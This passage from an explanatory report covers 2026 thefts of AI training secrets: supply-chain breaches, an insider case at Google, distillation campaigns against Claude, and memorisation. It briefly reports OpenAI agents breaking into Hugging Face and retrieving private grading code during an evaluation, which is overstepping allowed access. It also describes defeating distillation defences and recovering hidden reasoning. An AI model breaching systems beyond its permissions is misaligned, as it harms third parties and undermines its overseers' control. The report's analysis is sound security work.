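| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost for a developer 16 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, for large runs | 2.23× | $290 million |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8× | $400 million |
| Amodei's guess | 4× | $635 million |
| Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training | 10× (range 2× to 50×) | $2.2 billion ($250 million to $18 billion) |
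| MIRI | 60× | $23 billion |

A developer would wait for the methods to spread rather than pay $23 billion to match a $100 million model, so the higher figures are a poor measure of what stolen methods are worth.

To find where the savings had come from, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute, and all of them together reduced it less than tenfold. Two larger changes accounted for 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch to the transformer from an older design, the LSTM. The other was the discovery that developers should increase training data in step with model size.

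Both changes save a larger share of compute as training runs grow. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach one level of accuracy, but about a twenty-ninth to reach a stricter one. A small developer would therefore gain less from such methods than the table suggests. But Epoch AI warns that the study extrapolates to runs about 100,000 times larger than any in its experiments.

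Both changes have also been public for years, so nobody has to steal them. The historical rate mostly measures published progress, but the value of today's secrets depends on how far a leading developer's private methods are ahead of the public ones. No outsider has measured that gap, which is the biggest weakness of the $300 million figure.

The sum also leaves out researchers' pay, any income from launching a product sooner, and the experiments a thief could skip, which at OpenAI cost several times as much as the final runs. These omissions make it too low. But it also assumes that stolen methods work at once on the thief's machines, and it attributes to methods some gains that may have come from data, both of which could make it too high. Epoch AI suspects that better data, much of it synthetic, explains most of the recent progress. If so, someone who stole only the code would miss much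 of the benefit.

### What a thief needs to use stolen methods

A stolen training recipe is of little use without processors, data and engineers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's compute and methods that are 16 months old. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, the older methods put it at a further fourfold disadvantage, making the total fortyfold. Stealing the leader's methods would still leave it at a tenfold disadvantage. According to Nolan, Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion in spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which a rival could not get by stealing code.

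This argument applies well to small thieves, but much less well to a government or large company that has the machines and lags in methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief without the machines can also sell the material to someone who has them. The argument applies mainly to pretraining. Many post-training and inference techniques need little compute, so a small team could apply a stolen one to an open-weight model.

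DeepSeek is the usual example of how much money good methods can save. The Chinese company reported that the final training run of its V3 model used $5.6 million of compute, yet V3 and its successor R1 competed with leading American models on several tests. DeepSeek said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a SemiAnalysis estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware and about $1.6 billion on servers in total.

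These figures are consistent because they measure different things. DeepSeek can use its machines for many models and for serving customers, so only part of their cost belongs to V3. The $5.6 million covers the final run but excludes the research, so it isn't the full cost of developing the model. If the final run took the same share of research compute as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the research compute behind V3 would have cost roughly $25 million to $58 million, before salaries, though that is a guess by analogy. A thief who had the recipe, the data and access to the machines might be able to repeat the run for about $5.6 million, without paying for the research that figure excludes.

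DeepSeek's results do not show that it stole anything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute them at least partly to its own technical innovations and to distillation. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) said that American developers' training data and algorithmic secrets are vulnerable to intruders and insiders, but that Chinese researchers are innovative and it would be a mistake to base policy on the idea that theft explains all their progress.

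### How long a stolen secret stays valuable

Rivals often work out new methods for themselves. After OpenAI released o1, the first model that reasoned at length before answering, several other developers produced reasoning models within months, as Epoch AI recounts. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Once other researchers know that something works, they know where to put their effort. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that any new frontier capability is likely to be widely available in less than a year.

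If a secret lasts six months and a training run takes three, a thief may have time for only one or two runs before competitors catch up. The thief would then get the $300 million saving once or twice, or not at all if it had no run ready to start.

Quick imitation is weak evidence that theft is pointless, because a rival that matches a model's abilities may not have rediscovered its methods. It may have hired people who knew them, trained on the model's answers, or stolen the methods without anyone finding out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect some secrets to be valuable for only weeks and others for years. Rivals have less to work from when a method leaves no trace in the model's behaviour.

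The short useful life of stolen secrets also matters less if the thief keeps access. An employee or an undetected intruder can keep passing on new methods as the old ones lose their value. A rival can rediscover a method but not expert-written data, so it has to pay experts to produce its own. Such data stays useful for training until models can already solve the problems it contains.

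## How have training data and code been stolen or exposed?

Thieves have gained access to AI companies' data and code through tampered software, suppliers and employees. Accounts of these thefts are not equally reliable. A hacker selling stolen files may exaggerate what is in them, and the company may understate the loss to reassure customers and investors. Court evidence is more reliable because the other side can challenge it, but few of these thefts have led to a trial.

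### LiteLLM and Mercor

Programmers usually build software partly from packages, ready-made code that other people maintain, which they install from public collections such as PyPI and npm. In a software supply-chain attack, an intruder reaches a target by tampering with outside software that the target installs, so one corrupted package can reach thousands of companies.

LiteLLM is a package that connects programs to the AI services of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. In March 2026, the hacking group TeamPCP published two tampered versions of it on PyPI. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the group had obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's login details through an earlier attack on Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. The tampered versions collected passwords, cloud-account keys and other secrets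 from the computers that ran them and sent them to the attackers.

The versions stayed online for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM was downloaded 97 million times a month, or roughly 90,000 times every 40 minutes. Many of those would have been repeat downloads or requests for older versions, so probably fewer than 90,000 computers were affected, but thousands of companies could easily have been affected.

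One victim was Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits doctors, lawyers, bankers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that Mercor had confirmed a breach and called itself "one of thousands of companies" hit by the LiteLLM attack. Mercor hired outside investigators but did not answer specific questions about what the thieves claimed to have.

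Those claims came from Lapsus$, an older extortion group, which said it had taken up to four terabytes of data and began auctioning it. It published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that Lapsus$ had some of Mercor's data but don't confirm how much. It is also unclear how the group got the data. Security researchers think TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$, so TeamPCP may have passed on stolen login details.

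The Next Web breaks down the Mercor data, based on court filings and the hackers' own claims, into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The filings may repeat the hackers' figures, since the first lawsuit dates from April 1, only days after the breach became public. If the figures are right, nearly three-quarters of the data is interviews and identity documents. The breakdown does not separately list datasets that Mercor made for its customers, though the source code or the database could contain parts of them.

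Mercor's customers had reason to worry about the instructions that come with an order as well as the datasets, because details such as how to grade an answer could reveal a customer's methods. According to Wired, as cited by The Next Web, Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI was investigating but continued its projects, and Anthropic had not commented publicly.

Meta has not commented publicly either, so the pause is known only from Wired's reporting. The pause suggests that Meta took the risk seriously, but doesn't show that thieves obtained its methods. Nolan describes the loss of customers' datasets and project details as unconfirmed. If the loss did happen, a single break-in at a shared supplier exposed several competitors, as the Fireworks breach did later in the year.

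### The May 2026 worm

On May 11, 2026, TeamPCP released a self-spreading program, or worm, called Mini Shai-Hulud. It stole software developers' login details and used them to publish tampered versions of packages they maintained. *Cyber Brief (May 2026)* (2026), from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, counts more than 160 tampered packages on npm and PyPI. The tampered versions came through the projects' genuine publishing systems, so checking a package's publisher would not have been enough to detect them.

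One of the first projects affected was TanStack, a popular set of free tools for building user interfaces. It isn't specific to AI, but OpenAI's programmers use it. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the worm infected two employees' computers and used them to get into some of the company's internal code repositories, where programmers keep code and its history. OpenAI said the attackers took "limited credential material", such as login keys, but no other information or code.

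OpenAI said it had confirmed that nothing except credentials left the repositories. It was less firm about its intellectual property more generally, saying only that it had found no evidence of a compromise. The strength of that finding depends on how much its records would have captured. An outside forensics firm took part in the investigation, but the public account comes from OpenAI.

The repositories also held the company's code-signing certificates, which phones and computers use to check that an app comes from OpenAI. A thief might be able to use one to pass off a malicious program as ChatGPT, even to people who had never used TanStack. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had done this. It blocked new approvals under the old certificates, replaced them, and gave Mac users until June 12 to update their apps.

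After an earlier attack on another package, OpenAI had begun to introduce settings that block packages published very recently, but the two infected machines did not have them yet. OpenAI said the settings would have stopped the download, which is plausible because people often find and remove tampered packages within hours.

#### Mistral's repositories

The worm also reached Mistral AI, a French developer that sells access to its models and releases the weights of some. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) traces the problem to one developer's device. The attackers published tampered versions of the packages that customers use to connect their programs to Mistral's models. The tampered versions were available for about three hours on each of the two collections.

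A mistake in the npm versions prevented their malicious code from running. The PyPI version worked and stole login details from Linux machines. According to a Microsoft analysis that CERT-EU summarises, it could also damage systems in Israel or Iran. Mistral closed its investigation on May 14 and reported no impact on its global infrastructure.

TeamPCP then offered about 450 Mistral repositories for sale, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The group said they contained about five gigabytes of code for training, fine-tuning, testing and running models, including code for future projects. It asked for $25,000, said the price was negotiable, and promised to sell to only one buyer. It threatened to publish the files for free if nobody bought them within a week.

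Mistral confirmed the attackers had compromised one of its code-management systems but said the affected data was not part of its core repositories. It also said they had not compromised its hosted services, its users' data, or its research and testing environments. This fits the advisory if "global infrastructure" means the systems that train and run its models. Both sides could also be partly right, since the thieves may have taken 450 real repositories that Mistral considers unimportant. Without a list of the contents, outsiders can't tell whether these included valuable training code.

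A five-gigabyte archive is too small to hold a large model at two bytes per weight, since a model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes in that form. It is also too small for a full pretraining corpus. But it has ample room for training code, settings and notes, and for a small set of expert-written examples.

The price is a poor guide to the value of the files. It is tiny compared with the $300 million that better methods might save on a large training run, but the developers best able to use the code would take a serious legal risk by buying it. A buyer also could not be sure that the seller had kept no copy. TeamPCP may have had little idea what the code was worth, or may have wanted to sell it quickly before Mistral's methods went out of date.

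In May 2026, TeamPCP said that it had stolen roughly 4,000 private repositories belonging to GitHub, the site where many AI developers keep their code. According to CERT-EU, GitHub confirmed that intruders had breached about 3,800 after an employee installed a malicious add-on for a code editor. GitHub found no evidence that the breach had affected customer data outside those repositories. TeamPCP's figures can rarely be checked against a victim's, but this one was close, which makes the group's figure of 450 for Mistral more believable. The match is only weak evidence that the group described the contents accurately.

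#### The September resale

On September 17, 2026, somebody advertised Mistral's source code on a cybercrime forum. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that Mistral denied any intrusion into its systems. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reported that the code on offer looked much like the material from May. If it was the same material, the seller could have had Mistral's code without a new intrusion.

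By then, police had arrested two Australians, aged 21 and 23, who have faced charges since August 26 as alleged core members of TeamPCP, according to Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026). The Australian Federal Police, who worked with the FBI, say the group compromised more than a thousand organisations and stole the login details of over half a million users. The forum advertisement appeared three weeks after the arrests, so other people probably had copies of whatever was on sale.

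### Linwei Ding and Google

Employees can steal files without breaking in, because they already have access to them. Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, where it trains its AI models. He had access to confidential documents about the machines and the software. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 files from Google's network to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023.

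The files described Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and its systems built on graphics processors. They also covered the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card that moves data between machines. Together, this hardware and software let a developer run a large training job quickly and without constant failures. The charges did not concern model weights or training text.

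Meanwhile, Ding was pursuing a career in China. In June 2022, the head of Rongshu, an early-stage AI company, offered him a job as chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. By May 2023, Ding had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing AI supercomputers. In November, he circulated a Zhisuan document that mentioned the team's experience with Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

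#### How Google found out

Google had security measures that should have made this difficult. It let only staff who needed the documents for their work see them, logged file transfers, and compared where employees scanned their badges with where they logged in. But Ding was authorized to see the documents. He copied text from them into a notes program on his work laptop and uploaded the notes as PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. In December 2023, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office in the United States on three days when Ding was in China.

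Google didn't notice Ding's uploads until he uploaded more files that month. He told an investigator that he wanted the files as a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier uploads. On December 29, after he had resigned, Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. It then searched its logs of his activity, which nobody had checked for theft before, and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The first was 19 months old.

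#### The verdict and the sentence

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. They later expanded the charges to seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires proof that the defendant intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. At trial, the defence argued that Ding had never used, shared or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

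The jury found him guilty on all 14 counts on January 29, 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, the evidence covered more than 2,000 pages of confidential material. It also showed that he had told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning.

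Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions in August. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and to Zhisuan's plans to serve state bodies. The indictment dates both to late 2023, months after the main uploads. The theft convictions stand because they require no link to a foreign state (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*).

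On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

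Ding is appealing, and the US government still treats the case as a matter of national security. In October, the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions cover five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). They are an executive branch decision and do not change the judge's finding on espionage.

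Ding's case is strong evidence that an insider can copy a large amount of material about a leading developer's training systems, but much weaker evidence that the copying helped anyone. Ding told investors what he could build, but he needed money and so had a reason to overpromise. Replicating Google's platform would also have taken thousands of suitable chips.

### OpenAI's private code

In June 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a cybersecurity start-up, gained access to OpenAI's internal code on GitHub. They reported it to OpenAI on June 24, and the story became public on September 18. According to *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026), the researchers started at OpenAI's online user forum, whose software included an outdated component with a known flaw. Once inside, they found a mistake in the login system that the forum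 shared with more sensitive internal services. They told OpenAI about the mistake, then took over an employee's account to see how far the problem went.

The researchers used Anthropic's Claude models to develop the attack. On June 23, an attempt with one model worked on their own copy of the forum software but failed against OpenAI's forum, which had an extra protection. The next day, Anthropic released a newer model, which quickly found a way past that protection. OpenAI released a fix within 14 hours of the report.

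The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources said that the repository contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". If they were right, the researchers could have accessed the kind of material that the previous month's worm had reportedly not affected. But the phrase could mean anything from the methods behind the next model to routine training code, and the researchers may not have read or copied everything in the repository.

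Other people could probably have found the first flaw too. The component's developers had fixed it about a year earlier, so its existence was public while OpenAI's forum remained exposed. That is a reason to check for earlier intruders, though it isn't evidence that there were any.

In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation, and agents also retrieved private grading code from OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI (2026) said that the pre-release model involved was an internal research prototype, which it later deactivated and encrypted.

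### Suno's source code

A leak can also damage a company by revealing where its training data came from. In July 2026, *A hacker accessed Suno source code* (Holt, 2026) reported that a hacker had obtained code from Suno, which makes a program that generates songs. The code reportedly shows how the company scraped, or automatically copied, millions of songs.

Suno said that the breach happened in November and that "no sensitive personal information was compromised". The statement does not establish how much code the hacker took or whether the account of the scraping is accurate. A competitor might learn from the code how to build a similar collection. Musicians and record companies could cite the code as evidence that Suno used their work, even if Suno's technical methods became outdated.

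### Thefts that nobody reports

These cases became public because someone had a reason to disclose them. Extortion groups advertise what they steal to get paid, and security researchers publish their findings to build a reputation. Ding's case became public because Google found the uploads and the government prosecuted him. An intelligence service that copied a developer's training code would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

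Victims often do not disclose these thefts. A hacker stole product secrets from OpenAI in 2023, according to press reports covered in ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. OpenAI did not announce the breach at the time because the hacker had taken no customer data, according to TheBlaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023*, which relays a New York Times report. A company may have to tell customers when their personal details are stolen, and they may sue, but it may be the only party that knows when its training recipe is stolen.

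The known cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often theft happens, which route is most common, or how much of it governments commit. They probably overrepresent careless thieves and those who wanted publicity. Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet Google took 19 months to find the first uploads, and a more careful employee might have escaped notice.

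Counting headlines can also overstate the number of thefts. Headlines would probably suggest two thefts from Mistral in 2026, although the September sale may have involved the same files as the one in May. None of these cases includes a confirmed theft of a leading developer's full training corpus. Perhaps nobody has managed one, or perhaps a victim has not noticed or has chosen not to disclose it.

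The table sets what thieves and other outsiders have said against what each company has acknowledged.

| Case | Claims by thieves or other outsiders | What the company acknowledges | Still unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor, March 2026 | Lapsus$: up to four terabytes, including source code and database records | A breach linked to LiteLLM | Whether thieves have AI developers' datasets or methods |
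| OpenAI, May 2026 | – | Two infected staff computers and the loss of limited credentials | Any loss beyond what OpenAI's investigation found |
| Mistral, May 2026 | TeamPCP: about 450 repositories, including training code | Tampered packages and a compromised code-management system, but no loss from core repositories | What the repositories contain |
| Mistral, September 2026 | An anonymous seller: Mistral's source code | No new intrusion | Whether the files are the same as in May |
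| GitHub, May 2026 | TeamPCP: roughly 4,000 private repositories | About 3,800 repositories | What the thieves did with them |
| Google, 2022–23 | Ding's defence: he never used, passed on or tried to sell the documents | Unauthorised uploads, which prosecutors put at more than 1,000 files | Whether anyone else used the material |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Hacktron: access to internal code; unnamed sources: "algorithmic secrets" | A flaw that it fixed within 14 hours of the report | Which secrets were within reach, and whether anyone else got in |
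| Suno, reported July 2026 | Press reports: code showing how it scraped millions of songs | A breach in November, with no loss of sensitive personal information | How much code leaked and how accurate the account of the scraping is |

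## What can outsiders learn or copy from a model's answers alone?

Anyone who can send requests to a model can learn something from its answers without breaking into the developer's systems. A competitor can train its own model on those answers, and a persistent user can sometimes get a model to repeat passages from its training data. In 2024, researchers worked out part of the weights of two OpenAI models from the numbers returned by the paid interface.

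### How distillation works

In distillation, a student model learns from the answers of a teacher model. The student's developer sends the teacher many requests, saves the answers and fine-tunes the student on them. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that the tokens to predict are the teacher's. *DistillGuard* (2026) cites Stanford's Alpaca and other early projects that gave small open models substantial abilities this way. A few thousand requests, costing tens of dollars, can be enough.

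The teacher's written reasoning is especially valuable. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), students trained on the teacher's full reasoning completed 41.5% of the website tasks, while those trained on its actions alone completed 33.6%. Students trained on reasoning cut off at 500 characters completed only 31.0%, probably because they learned to break off in the middle of a thought.

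A student model trained on a teacher model's answers does not get the teacher's weights, training data or code. It may also fail to learn from the answers, since small models can struggle with reasoning from much stronger ones, according to *Beyond Imitation* (2026). Imitation also limits the student's performance, as *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. The student does not reliably pick up the teacher's safeguards either. If the saved answers are all about programming, for example, they contain few refusals to imitate.

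Further training can raise that ceiling. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on the same mathematics questions by distillation, by reinforcement learning, or by one after the other. Reinforcement learning beat distillation in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. Distillation increased the number of problems a student could solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made those occasional successes regular. The researchers tried the combination only on models with up to 3 billion weights, but developers of large models already train in this order.

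### The accusations of February 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of running covert distillation campaigns. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Evidence specific to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request records that led to individual researchers |
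| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agent skills, coding, data analysis and computer vision | Request records that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | Request records, server details, and timing that matched its product plans |

MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges, while DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1%. Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was watching MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model.

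DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which supplies rewards for reinforcement learning rather than text to imitate. It also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer.

Anthropic says it identified each developer with high confidence and that other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. It is well placed to know who used its service, but it described its records without publishing them. It also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with these developers and used the announcement to argue for restricting chip exports to China.

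DeepSeek had faced similar allegations about its R1 model in early 2025, which its researchers rebutted, according to Javaheri and colleagues. In June 2026 Anthropic made a further accusation, this time against Alibaba. The company did not respond to a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common technique and the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". His argument is about Anthropic's motives and does not address who was operating the accounts.

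### Larger campaigns and resold conversations

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that the June accusation concerned 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five of them. The periods differ, so the table adds a daily average. For Alibaba and Moonshot, this average assumes that the counts cover all of May, June and July.

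| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These are counts of exchanges, not training examples. Over one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their models' work. Moonshot kept at least some of those exchanges for training.

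The forwarding also exposed customers' data. One DeepSeek user was working with data from a Russian defence agency, and the forwarded requests included valid login details for a government database. Anthropic's report describes that database, so a company the customer had never chosen to deal with had seen the material.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese users go through resellers known as "transfer stations". These run large numbers of accounts, some opened with false identities or stolen cards, and charge as much as 70 to 90% below the official price, according to Uren. Their customers include students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. The resellers keep prices low partly by selling records of customers' conversations to model developers. According to Anthropic, SenseTime trained partly on purchased conversations of this kind, and MiniMax set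 up its own reseller through a shell company.

Other American developers have made similar complaints. Google cited an attack involving 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to Lawfare, and on September 30 OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

### Theft, breach of terms or ordinary practice

Anthropic and Ai2 both accept distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic calls it legitimate and widely used, and says that leading developers distil their own models to make cheaper versions. It objects to large, covert campaigns that copy a model without permission. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on answers from Qwen and DeepSeek models and disclosed this.

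Anthropic's evidence best supports a charge of breach of terms, because Anthropic bars access from China and the accused companies allegedly hid who they were. "Theft" fits some of the conduct better than the rest. A reseller who uses a stolen credit card or login key has stolen from its owner, whatever happens to the answers afterwards. A company that buys answers and trains on them has broken a condition of sale, but the seller still has the model and has often received some payment. The seller's loss is that its model is worth less once a cheaper rival can do similar things.

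### How much of the rivals' progress does it explain?

The volumes are large enough to be useful for training. Olmo 3's 32B model used about 2.25 million examples for supervised fine-tuning, so the 13 million exchanges attributed to MiniMax could have filled several such sets. DeepSeek's 150,000 would have been less than 7% of one, though a small set of good examples can be enough. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

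American agencies go much further. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's name outside China) and called distillation the "critical core" of their development. The agencies infer this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication. The scale shows that the companies valued the answers, but not how much the answers improved their models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured distillation's part in China's AI sector as a whole.

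According to the advisory, DeepSeek copied from American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But the models listed include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which followed in September. DeepSeek had released the original R1 in January 2025. It could have used the newer models to train later versions, but the advisory doesn't distinguish between versions. The advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b, whose weights anyone may download, among the models that Moonshot distilled.

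The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek had said the figure excluded its research and its experiments on data.

A White House memo of April 2026 made the more modest claim that the copies do not match the originals' full capabilities but let foreign companies sell similar models for less, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). This fits the experiments better. Distillation adds to an already pretrained model, and pretraining takes chips, data and skill that conversations with Claude do not provide. Measuring directly how much the American answers helped would require training the same Chinese model with and without them, and only the accused companies could do that.

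### What governments have done

In the April memo, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios promised to share information with companies, develop good practice and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren was unimpressed and doubts that Washington can do much, because the resellers serve a large and profitable market, and AI companies are only one part of it. In mid-June, the government planned to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, but held back to avoid a dispute with Beijing.

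It had still not put Chinese open-weight developers on the list over distillation by mid-October, according to Zhou (*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, 2026). China had by then threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026).

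A bipartisan bill in Congress, reported in October, would have the federal standards institute, NIST, write guidance on distillation (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) urges Congress to pass another bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which she argues would give the United States time to develop its models safely.

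### Defences and what they cost honest users

A request meant to produce training data can look exactly like an ordinary one. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which becomes suspicious only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. The company therefore searches for coordinated accounts, bans them and shares its findings with other developers. It can also ask customers it suspects to prove their identity, but this requires honest customers to hand over documents, and the resellers use forged ones or pay people in poor countries to pass the checks in person.

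None of this works well against conversations bought from resellers. Real users wrote those requests for their own purposes, so they lack the repetitive pattern that reveals a campaign.

Developers also make the answers less useful for training other models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hide their models' full reasoning and return a summary, so honest users cannot check how the model reached its answer. Javaheri and colleagues tested this defence on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They had a weak model expand the summaries and final answers into full-length reasoning, then trained a student model on the result. After reinforcement learning, the student improved about as much as it would have if trained on the hidden reasoning. The expanded reasoning had to be as useful for training as the original, but did not have to match it.

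According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek obtained Claude's hidden reasoning itself. Anthropic's interface returned a coded reference in place of the reasoning, and the two companies found a way to have Claude turn the reference back into text. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation that contains such reasoning. The restriction also affects developers who have legitimate reasons to edit a conversation.

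A more aggressive approach alters the answers to make them worse training data. Antidistillation sampling selects the teacher's words partly to harm any student trained on them, which also makes the teacher's answers worse. Javaheri and colleagues tried three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three harmed the student at first, but after reinforcement learning, the students trained on the two milder versions almost caught up with one trained on unaltered answers. Only the strongest version had a lasting effect, and few customers would pay for a model that had lost 86% of its accuracy, when even a 10% loss would probably be too much.

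*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes changing the style of answers instead, because students seem to gain much of their reasoning ability by copying style. How well any such defence appears to work depends on the attacker. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) recommends stating how many requests the attacker can send, how many different prompts it has, and which features of the interface it can use. Javaheri and colleagues' results suggest also stating whether the attacker trains the student further.

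The American agencies advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. Most customers would be unaffected, but anyone wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it. A programmer might then spend days on a bug that the provider introduced on purpose.

### Memorised training data

A model can predict the next token of most text fairly well from a general knowledge of language and facts. A phone number follows no pattern, so the model can predict it only by storing it. Each time a passage recurs in the training data, the model becomes more likely to store it, which is one reason developers remove duplicates. Famous books are hard to deduplicate because people quote them all over the web.

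Researchers usually measure memorisation by giving a model the beginning of a passage, x, and calculating the probability that it continues with the exact original text, s:

P(s | x) = Π p(sₜ | x, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁).

If a passage has probability P of appearing in one attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in N attempts is 1 − (1 − P)^N. When P = 0.1, the chance for ten attempts is about 65%.

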